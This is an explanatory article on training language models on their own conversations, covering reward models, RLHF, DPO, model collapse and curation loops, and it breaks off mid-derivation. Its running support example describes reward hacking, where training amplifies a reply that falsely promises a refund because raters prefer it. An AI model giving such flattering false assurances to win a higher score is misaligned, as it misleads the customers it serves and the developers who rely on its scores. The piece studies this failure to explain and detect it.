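# Training language models on their own conversations: reward-model and preference-data pitfalls

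## What does it mean to train a language model on its own conversations?

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on trillions of words, mostly written by people, and then train it to answer questions and follow instructions in a second stage called post-training. People once wrote most of the material for the second stage too, but much of it now comes from language models, often from the model being trained. The model writes conversations, a person or a program picks out the better replies, and the developer trains the model on the result. Self-generated dialogue data means conversations in which the model, or an earlier version of it, wrote one or both sides.

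Training a model on its own conversations is inexpensive and often works. It can also narrow the range of the model's responses, teach the model to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, or shift its responses away from the data the developer used to build the scorer. An example and a few formulas make this easier to follow.

### One support conversation

A customer of a music-streaming service writes that her card shows two charges for March. The assistant asks for the dates, she answers that both fall on the 3rd, and the assistant now has to reply. Suppose the second charge is a temporary hold by her bank that will lapse within five days, and the assistant cannot issue refunds.

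If x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply, the model is a probability distribution π(y|x), usually called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The developer samples two replies. The accurate reply explains the hold and asks her to write back if the charge is still there on the 8th. The soothing reply apologises twice and falsely promises that a refund is on its way.

The simplest way to change the policy is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects good replies and adjusts the model's weights to make those replies more probable, by minimising the average of −log π(y|x) over the collection. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that every token in the collection counts equally. All the selection happens before training, so a poor reply that gets into the collection affects the model as much as a good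 one.

Judging which of two replies is better is usually easier than writing an excellent one. So a person reads both and marks the accurate one as chosen and the soothing one as rejected, which gives the developer a preference pair.

### From a preference to a score

A reward model turns many such pairs into a number for any reply. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

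$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the accurate reply scores 2 and the soothing one scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the accurate one 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. The formula also assumes that each reply has one hidden score, the same for every rater, so it averages together the preferences of customers who want comfort and customers who want information.

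The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe this kind of selection as a way both to get better answers without changing the weights and to filter training data. Suppose for simplicity that the model can produce only our two replies, and produces the accurate one 30% of the time. Best-of-4 then returns the accurate reply whenever it appears at least once in four samples, which happens 76% of the time.

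Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the weights instead. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for departing from a fixed reference model π_ref, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence measures this departure. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over replies that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models agree. β sets how heavily the departure is penalized.

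This problem has an exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal RLHF policy multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by exp(score/β), then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. In the two-reply example with β = 1, the accurate reply gets a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and the soothing one gets 0.7 × e = 1.90, so the accurate reply's share rises from 30% to 54%. Its share is 76% with β = 0.5 and nearly 100% with β = 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its score, so the policy only reweights replies the reference model could already write.

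Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it is a sum over all possible replies. Standard RLHF therefore approaches the solution by sampling, scoring and making small updates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sum. Solving the last equation for the score gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and because Z(x) is the same for both replies to one conversation, it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that needs only preference pairs, with y_w for the chosen reply and y_l for the rejected one:

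$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here s(y) is the score that the policy's own probabilities imply for a reply. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both replies in every pair score zero and each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. Each update then pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down, giving the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

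The developer can repeat this process, and each pass is called a round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common recipe, online DPO. In each round, the developer samples K replies to each prompt from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one, and applies the DPO loss.

### Where the model's own output enters

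In the support conversation, the model wrote the assistant's final reply, which is the most familiar way for its output to get into the data. A model can also write the customer's turns. The preference data for the Instruct version of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains roughly 260,000 prompts. Of these, 5,000 are "self-talk", where a language model wrote the user's follow-up requests. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a user simulator, a model that plays the human side, talks with the assistant throughout reinforcement learning. The simulator's lines are excluded from the loss, so the assistant does not learn to imitate them, but they still determine which situations it practises on.

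An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare replies, can also supply the preference label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a model with 8 billion parameters write help conversations of one to three turns, each opening in the voice of a random persona, and sample the last reply twice. A larger model then voted 32 times on which reply was better, with the order shuffled. On average, 92% of the votes on a pair went the same way, but consistent votes can still be wrong. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while machine labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias.

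The model being trained can also be the judge. For tasks without an easily checkable answer, DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and had the model in training grade replies against written criteria, using only a small set of human annotations. Earlier, similar methods include self-rewarding training, where the model labels its own preference pairs, and Constitutional AI, where a model judges replies by a list of written principles.

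The last way a model influences its own training is through its weights, since each round starts from those the previous round produced. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short algorithm for this loop that updates the policy every round and keeps the reference model fixed. A developer could also update the reference model to the latest weights each time. The penalty would then limit how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves overall. With β = 1 and the same scores in every round, the accurate reply's share would go from 30% to 54%, then 76%, and reach 98% after five rounds, the same result as a single round with β = 0.2. This helps if the scores are right, but if they favour the soothing reply, the error compounds in the same way.

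### Why developers do it

The plainest reason to train a model on its own conversations is money. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that one human preference sample costs about $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Their synthetic help conversations cost about one cent each, including the judging. They trained three base models on human and synthetic data, spending the same amount on each type. At every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data on helpfulness. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars, after which performance levelled off and, for one model, fell. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it passed the best synthetic helpfulness result for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarisation.

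A language model also graded the finished models, so preferences shared by judge models could have inflated the results for synthetic data. On helpfulness, the grader agreed with two human readers 72% and 76% of the time, while the readers agreed with each other 80% of the time, but this check covered only 50 comparisons and both readers were co-authors. The flat curve may be the more instructive result. It appeared in a single pass, without looping, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect that a single writer and a single judge contribute less and less new information. Human labels have also kept some of their value. Lambert reports in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

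Long conversations are scarce as well as costly. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) note that open training sets consist mainly of single exchanges. They compared a model's replies late in a conversation with its replies to the same question asked alone. A win rate of 50% for the late replies would mean the conversation did no harm. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations, less than 5% of the mixture, to the preference data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model raised the win rate from 35% to 41%. Supervised fine-tuning on similar data raised it more, from 30% to 43%, but lowered the model's scores on tests of instruction-following and general knowledge by about five points each.

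Other models wrote the conversations in those experiments. The argument for using the model's own conversations is different and concerns on-policy data, meaning replies from the current policy. Suppose the assistant often calls the bank's hold a real charge in its first sentence. A collection of good human replies contains none that begin this way, so it has no examples of how to recover. Lambert compares this to imitation learning, where a student copies a teacher's actions. If the student errs with probability ε per step on the teacher's examples, its total loss over L steps on its own can grow like εL². With corrections on the student's own attempts, this can drop to εL. Lambert offers this as an analogy because the classical result counts right and wrong actions, while language models work with whole distributions.

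*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, provides some direct evidence. DPO on a 9-billion-parameter model's own replies came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. With another model's replies and everything else equal, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. The other model was smaller, at 3 billion parameters, so reply quality could explain part of the gap, though the researchers attribute it to the source of the replies.

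Kim and colleagues prove a sharper version for a simplified class of policies. To reach an error of ε, on-policy DPO needs a number of labels that grows like log(1/ε), while any method that uses only the starting model's replies needs a number that grows like 1/ε². Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes a fixed number of extra labels with on-policy DPO, but a hundred times as many labels with the other methods. The proof assumes that labels follow people's true preferences. Fresh replies need fresh labels, however, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes how expensive it is to keep a judge labeling replies during training. Because people are slow, developers use a model as the judge instead. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

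### How the failures differ

Model collapse is a loss of diversity and accuracy through repeated training on model output. It can happen without a scorer. Suppose the developer fine-tunes each round on the previous model's replies. Bank holds explain most double charges, so most replies mention holds. A few customers do have two accounts, but replies about second accounts are rare. In some round the sample contains none by chance, so the next model has no examples of them to learn from, and eventually a customer with two accounts gets an explanation of bank holds.

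Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but what the developer wanted it to measure stays the same or gets worse. Suppose the raters cannot check whether a refund went through, and tend to prefer the soothing reply. The reward model gives that reply 3 and the accurate one 2. Under the formulas above, with β = 0.5, training then raises the soothing reply's share from 70% to about 95%. The average score rises even though no refunds go through. In a milder case, the Olmo 3 developers observed that the chosen reply in a preference pair tends to be the longer one, partly because LLM judges favor longer replies. Models trained on such pairs become wordy, so for chat the developers kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

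Distribution drift occurs when the policy's replies move away from the data used to train the policy or its reward model. After several rounds of training, the assistant might answer billing questions with a table of dates, a case number and a checklist. If raters never compared two replies like that, the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Liu and colleagues find that many reward models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format shifts. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has the same problem, even without a reward model, because the loss keeps adjusting the probabilities of replies that the policy no longer writes.

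A developer who watches only the average score could miss all of this. They can detect collapse by sampling the same question many times and counting the different answers, and hacking by comparing the promises with the refund ledger. Drift shows up as distance from the old pairs, and it may be harmless, since the table of dates could be better than anything in the data. Hacking can happen without drift, since the soothing reply was already in the first batch. But the failures also make each other worse. Drift moves the policy toward replies where the scorer makes larger errors, and a policy that settles on one high-scoring template also loses variety.

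Rafailov and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate and preventing it from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. If the reward model is wrong about replies the reference model already writes, the penalty can only limit how much that error changes the policy.

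## Does a model get worse when it copies its own text?

In a loop with no scorer, replies about second accounts can drop out by chance, and how quickly depends on how rare they are and how many conversations each round includes. Suppose the policy writes 200 support conversations per round, about 1% of them concern a second account, and the developer trains the next policy on all 200.

### What a perfect copier loses

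A sample of 200 contains two of these second-account replies on average, but the chance that it contains none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Suppose the next policy copies its training sample perfectly, writing each kind of reply exactly as often as it appeared there. Any kind of reply missing from the sample then has probability zero permanently.

If the reply survives the first round, its share still changes by chance. With one copy in the sample, its share is 0.5% and it has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next round; with four copies, its share is 2% and that chance is 2%. The average share over many such loops stays at 1%, but once the reply disappears from a loop, it can't return. The chance that it disappears within ten rounds is about 70%. In the long run only one kind of reply remains, as Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively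 generated data*. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the second-account reply has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

Overall variety falls much more slowly. If p_i is the share of kind i, two replies drawn at random differ in kind with probability H = 1 − Σp_i². Now draw two replies from a perfect copier trained on n samples. With probability 1/n, both are copies of the same training reply, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they are copies of two separate draws from the previous policy, which differ with probability H. On average, then, H shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) per round, and after t rounds

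$$\mathbb{E}[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

With n = 200, ten rounds reduce H by about 5%, and it takes 138 rounds to halve it. A developer who tracks only an overall diversity score would barely notice a change over those ten rounds, even though they probably removed the second-account reply.

Biologists know this formula from genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a finite population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, shows that the perfect copier exactly matches the Wright–Fisher model of drift. *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, derives the same formula for animals with two copies of each gene, where N animals count as 2N samples.

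A larger sample protects more kinds of reply, but the rarest kinds are always at risk. With 100,000 conversations per round, the second-account reply is safe for a very long time, but a kind that makes up one conversation in 100,000 is missing from 37% of samples.

### Errors in fitting and sampling

Shumailov and colleagues describe two sources of error besides the sampling loss. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. The training procedure may also miss the best fit the model could represent. Either error can speed up the collapse or slow it down.

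Gilestro measured the direction of errors in several small networks. Two sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items absent from their training samples. They lost variety more slowly than a perfect copier, but also kept producing spurious items. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs and went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen rounds. Language models give every token some probability, so a rare reply's probability seldom reaches exactly zero, though one in a billion is little different from zero in practice.

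The developer's sampling settings can remove rare replies faster than chance does. Language models usually sample at a temperature τ, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the second-account reply depends on one token with a probability of 1%, and a single alternative has the other 99%. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At temperature 0.5, the 1% falls to about 0.01%. If the next policy learns these new probabilities and the developer samples at 0.5 again, it falls to about one in 100 million. Larger samples don't prevent this, because the temperature setting itself lowers the probability. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share, such as 95%, which in this example would remove the reply in one step.

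Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *FORTIFAI* that even a flawless model would produce skewed training text under common sampling methods. Xie and Hu (2026) write in their review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, that performance on rare cases deteriorates early.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

The experiment that made model collapse widely known combined several of these errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own, and trained the next model on the continuations. They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the setup favoured common text from the start.

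The researchers measured the damage by perplexity on real text, where lower is better. The first model reached a perplexity of 34, which means its predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 34 tokens. Later models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity rose. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models degraded only slightly when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles back in each round.

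In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected to an assumption in this work, first released in 2023, that each round's text replaces the previous round's. They pointed out that text on the internet accumulates. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. After each round they had the model write a new collection of the same size, then trained a fresh model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far, including the originals. Replacing the data raised the error on held-out stories in every configuration, and raised it faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell.

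They could prove why in a simpler case, linear regression, where each round fits a line to noisy predictions from the last one. Let c be the error after a single fit to the original data. After k fits, the expected errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,k,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64\,c$$

When new data replace old, each round adds its full noise to the noise from earlier rounds. If the data accumulate instead, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the dataset in that round, and because the error is squared, their noise contributes only 1/i² as much to it. After ten fits, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation, where c is the error after one fit.

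The larger training set only partly explains why keeping the original data helps. In a control experiment, each round's model trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset, and performance still degraded, though more slowly. In the regression case, the error under that scheme grows without limit, as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The drawback of keeping the originals is that the training set is ten times as large by the tenth round.

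Rare kinds of output can also disappear even when the average error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the damage but did not stop it. The later models still varied the main features but apparently no longer produced details such as glasses.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories, so the protection came from a fixed source, even though models wrote it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar result for networks of models that learn from each other. A model collapses if unstable data can reach it, directly or through other models. In the paper's example, one model trains only on another model's output and does not collapse, because the other model learns only from stable sources.

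If the developer adds m fresh reference conversations each round to a much larger number of self-generated ones, Gilestro's model predicts that diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its original level. One reference conversation per round keeps two thirds of the diversity, and ten keep 95%. In this case, diversity depends on the number of reference conversations and hardly at all on their share of the training set.

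The developer needs far more reference conversations to cover individual kinds of reply. They need 100 every round for a 63% chance of seeing the second-account reply at least once, and 10,000 for the same chance of seeing a kind that makes up one conversation in 10,000. Concentrating on one topic helps preserve its rare items. When Gilestro split 1,000 items into ten topics and used the whole budget on one, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when he spread the budget evenly.

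The rule about numbers applies to survival, and other goals call for other mixtures. Gilestro notes that the mixtures that minimise squared error in regression contain about 60% real data. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) examines how far a simple language model moves from its starting distribution, and concludes that the developer must limit the amount of synthetic text. It also finds that collapse always happens when there is no real text. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that two simple kinds of model are certain to collapse unless the data grow fast enough or the developer retains the data.

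### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Most of these experiments used tiny models, while reports of models improving on their own output usually came from large ones with carefully designed prompts and filters. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested the naive loop on more capable models, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In each of three rounds, the model wrote one billion tokens, and the researchers continued its pretraining on that text. The prompts were either empty or contained 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus.

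After every round they tested the models on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. The average scores were:

| Model | Prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | empty | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | empty | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
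| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The losses are small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points after three rounds, and the researchers give no error bars. But the average fell in every round of every run, which would be unlikely if self-training were harmless. Perplexity on the original corpus also ended higher in all six runs. With empty prompts, the 7B model's perplexity rose from 11.0 to 11.8. The 13B model's improved from 9.6 to 9.3 in the first round, but rose to 10.2 by the third.

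To check whether any extra training at these settings does some harm, the researchers trained the same starting models on a billion tokens from the corpus used in OLMo-2's second stage of pretraining. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6, so its decline seems to come from the synthetic text. The 13B model stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after a round of training on its own text. In another control, the 7B model was trained on text from the mixture it had already trained on, and its average rose to 66.3, mainly because its score on one reading test rose by 19 points. That result is hard to explain, and I would not rely on it much.

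The researchers also tried filtering by perplexity. They had the 7B model write three billion tokens from empty prompts, sorted the texts by the probability it assigned them, and trained on one third at a time. The average score was 59.8 after training on the most predictable third, 59.9 with the middle third and 59.5 with the least predictable. Unfiltered text had given 59.5. Filtering may have avoided the first round's small loss, but it produced no gain over the starting score of 59.9. Perplexity on the original corpus was slightly worse with each filter than without one.

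Diversity had no consistent link with the scores, although a loss of diversity would be the obvious explanation for the decline. Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by turning each text into a vector and computing the average dissimilarity between the vectors. It tended to fall over the rounds, but after three rounds, the 7B model with 64-token prompts had both the least diverse output and the best score of the three 7B runs. In the 13B model's first round with empty prompts, measured diversity rose while the score fell.

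This is evidence against a general loss of variety as the main cause. It is little help in detecting a loss of rare kinds of text, because an average over all pairs can stay almost level while they disappear, as the formula for H showed. Nakamura and colleagues point to quality instead. With GPT-4o as the judge, the original corpus was preferred to the 7B model's first-round text in 86% of comparisons, and to its third-round text in 98%.

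In this experiment, OLMo-2 trained on free text rather than dialogue. The model continued random snippets or started from nothing, with no user request to answer. A chat loop takes its prompts from actual requests, so part of each conversation comes from outside the model. The experiment shows that having 13 billion parameters did not by itself protect the model, but the size of the losses may differ in chat.

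Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten rounds in English, German and Turkish. Without a filter, compositionality (how regularly the meaning of a phrase follows from its parts) first rose and then fell. A developer who stopped measuring after the early rounds could have wrongly concluded that the training was improving the model.

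### Filtering out the model's own text

If self-generated text does the damage, a developer could try to remove it. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) work out when this can succeed in principle. They study a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a known class. Each turn, the adversary reveals one valid string and the generator answers with a string of its own. The generator wins if, from some turn on, it produces only valid, new strings. In the replay version, the adversary may also show the generator's earlier outputs back to it, including mistakes.

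In the easiest case, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the class, and replay does no harm. The generator repeats the first example it received, which must be genuine, until it has collected that many distinct ones. Because the generator has output nothing else up to that point, the adversary has no mistakes to feed back.

Replay does harm when the number of examples needed depends on the language. Suppose one possible language is all positive integers, and the generator is guaranteed to succeed on it after d examples. The adversary shows 1 to d, then repeats only the generator's own answers. The generator has to keep producing new positive integers. But the same sequence could also arise if the true language were all integers up to d, including zero and the negatives. Every answer above d would then be a mistake, and the repeated mistakes would look the same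 as true examples, so no generator can meet its guarantee for both languages.

Filtering works for any countable class of languages under a weaker goal, where the generator must succeed after some finite time that may also depend on the order of the examples. The algorithm ignores every string that matches one of its own past outputs. This is not enough on its own, because the adversary can wait to show a genuine example until the generator has produced the same string, and the filter then discards it. So the algorithm also avoids outputting certain strings that would distinguish two candidate languages, which lets it trust those strings when they appear.

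Racca and colleagues compare these steps to practices that developers already use. Ignoring one's own past outputs corresponds to data cleaning, provenance records and watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in generated text that let software recognise it later. Holding strings back corresponds to output filtering, and reduces variety. Even with these measures, a single replayed string is enough to defeat every generator for some classes too large to list. If the generator must commit to a whole language each turn, and the adversary may replay anything from that language, the adversary can defeat it with only four candidate languages.

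The theory assumes a worst-case adversary and exact copies. Real data collection is rarely adversarial, so the impossibility results are too pessimistic for most developers. But model-generated text is harder to recognise in practice, because people edit it, paraphrase it and mix it with their own. Researchers told Communications of the ACM that no method reliably separates synthetic from human text. Shumailov and colleagues call on the companies that build language models to coordinate and share information about where text came from.

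A developer who deliberately trains on the model's conversations can easily identify self-generated text, because the logs record who wrote each message. But the developer can't remove all of it without abandoning the method. Tracking where text came from still helps keep reference data clean, for instance when a customer pastes a chatbot's answer into a complaint.

As a compromise, *FORTIFAI* ignores single tokens instead of whole texts. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues observed that a fine-tuned model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself, so they changed the training loss to skip every token whose probability exceeds a threshold such as 90%. In their tests, which added fresh human text in each of six stages, models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance fell below a set level. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because in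 a toy version with a bell curve, 0.85 delayed the collapse but 0.80 could make the curve's spread grow without limit.

However, high probability suggests that the model wrote the text, not that the text is good. A false promise of a refund and a correct account of a bank hold can both be highly probable, so neither this loss nor a perplexity filter can distinguish them.

### Does collapse threaten real training?

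Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to error that grows without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off in the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

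Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming predictions come from experiments that delete all earlier data after each round, which no leading developer does in pretraining. Companies keep their old text, add new text and try to improve its quality. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper on collapse, told *Communications of the ACM* that collapse is an important consideration but not an imminent disaster. Schaeffer and colleagues do accept that the threat to rare data is real.

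Others worry about a milder problem. Yunzhen Feng of New York University said in the same article that naively mixing real and synthetic text slows the gains from larger models, so the same performance takes more data and money. *FORTIFAI* cites a result in which as little as 1% synthetic data caused collapse, but "collapse" there means that the model performs worse than one trained on real data, and that more data doesn't close the gap. A model with such a gap can still be very useful.

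I think the sceptics are right about pretraining, where completely replacing real text with synthetic text is unrealistic, but their case is weaker for training on self-generated dialogue. On-policy training uses replies from the current model, so the previous round's replies are out of date. This is closer to replacement than what happens on the internet. Real text is also scarcer in post-training. Gilestro cites documented pipelines in which more than 98% of the data were synthetic.

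However, if a round uses 100,000 conversations and only 2% of them (2,000) are fresh human ones, Gilestro's formula still predicts almost no loss of overall diversity. A kind of conversation that makes up one in 1,000 human conversations has an 86% chance of appearing among those 2,000. For one in 10,000, the chance is only 18%, so a developer who cares about such rare cases has to collect them deliberately.

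Developers also filter and verify the text, and the result depends on the kind of filter. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, filtering text by its success at a task sustained compositionality, while discarding text at random did not. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that published cases of self-improvement worked because people designed the prompts and checks, which added information the model lacked. In the support example, a check against the refund ledger would add such information and remove false promises. It could not restore the second-account reply once the policy had stopped producing it, and a filter based on people's preferences can eliminate a rare reply much faster than chance does.

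## What changes when only the preferred outputs are kept?

Collecting more conversations slows the random loss of rare replies but doesn't slow selection, because people choose between replies the same way however large the sample is.

Curation means keeping only the outputs that a person or a scorer prefers. For example, the image generator Midjourney answers each prompt with four pictures and lets the user ask for a larger version of one. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects the pictures that users enlarged. A developer who trains the next image model on JourneyDB is therefore using data filtered by users, without a reward model or a written description of what users like. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when this process is repeated.

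### The curation loop

In each round, the developer samples K outputs x₁, …, x_K from the current policy p_t, and a person keeps one of them. The chance that the person keeps x_k is

$$P(\text{keep } x_k)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k}e^{\,r(x_j)-r(x_k)}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula extended from two candidates to K. The developer repeats this many times and trains the next policy only on the outputs people kept. Ferbach and colleagues' main results assume unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution, so the next policy is exactly the distribution of the kept outputs.

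An output x can occupy any of the K places, and in each it competes with K − 1 rivals z. Its new probability is therefore

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K}{1+\sum_{\text{rivals } z}e^{\,r(z)-r(x)}}\right]$$

The factor after p_t(x) is always below K, so no output can become more than K times as probable in one round. If K is large, the denominator divided by K is close to the average of exp(reward) under the current policy, divided by exp(reward) for x itself. The formula becomes

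$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}\qquad\text{and after } t \text{ rounds}\qquad p_t(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x)}$$

The ideal RLHF policy is proportional to π_ref(x) e^{r(x)/β}. Curating for t rounds produces the same policy if the reference model is the initial policy and β = 1/t. One round matches RLHF with β = 1, and fifty rounds match RLHF with β = 0.02.

A developer who uses RLHF limits how far the policy may move by choosing β, but in the curation loop the developer can only limit it by stopping early. Each round of curation starts from the previous round's policy, so the restraint weakens every time. The same happens when an RLHF developer keeps updating the reference model, but that developer can at least see a penalty in the code.

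### Fifty rounds of a slight preference

Suppose the support assistant answers billing questions in a formal or a chatty style, each half the time, and people slightly prefer the chatty style, with a reward gap of 0.1. In a direct comparison, they would pick the chatty reply 52.5% of the time. A developer would need about 1,600 comparisons to distinguish this preference from indifference.

At large K, each round multiplies the odds of a chatty reply by e^0.1, or about 1.105. Odds that start even reach about 2.7 to 1 after ten rounds and 148 to 1 after fifty.

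| Round | Chatty share, large K | Chatty share, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 73% | 62% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 93% |

With two candidates (K = 2), both have the same style half the time at the start, so the person has nothing to choose between and the first step is half as large. For slight preferences, the step is about (K − 1)/K of its full size, so even Midjourney's four candidates give three quarters of it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an image experiment in which ten candidates gave nearly the same result as an unlimited number.

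People gain very little from this. They would prefer a reply from the round-50 policy to one from the original 51.2% of the time, while the assistant has almost entirely lost its formal style. The probability that two random replies differ in style falls from 50% to 1.3%. Random sampling alone would have lowered it to about 39% with 200 conversations per round, and would hardly have changed it with 100,000.

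For a chat model, the effect of keeping only the preferred outputs depends largely on which replies are compared with each other. If all K candidates answer the same customer, the reply about a second account is compared only with other replies to that customer, and it may well be kept. If the developer instead pools conversations on every subject and keeps the best-rated ones, customers with two accounts could disappear from the data just because their cases are tedious and earn low ratings. The formulas cover both cases, with p as the distribution of replies to one prompt in the first and of whole conversations in the second.

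### Reward rises until the variety runs out

At large K, the average of exp(reward) after one more round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

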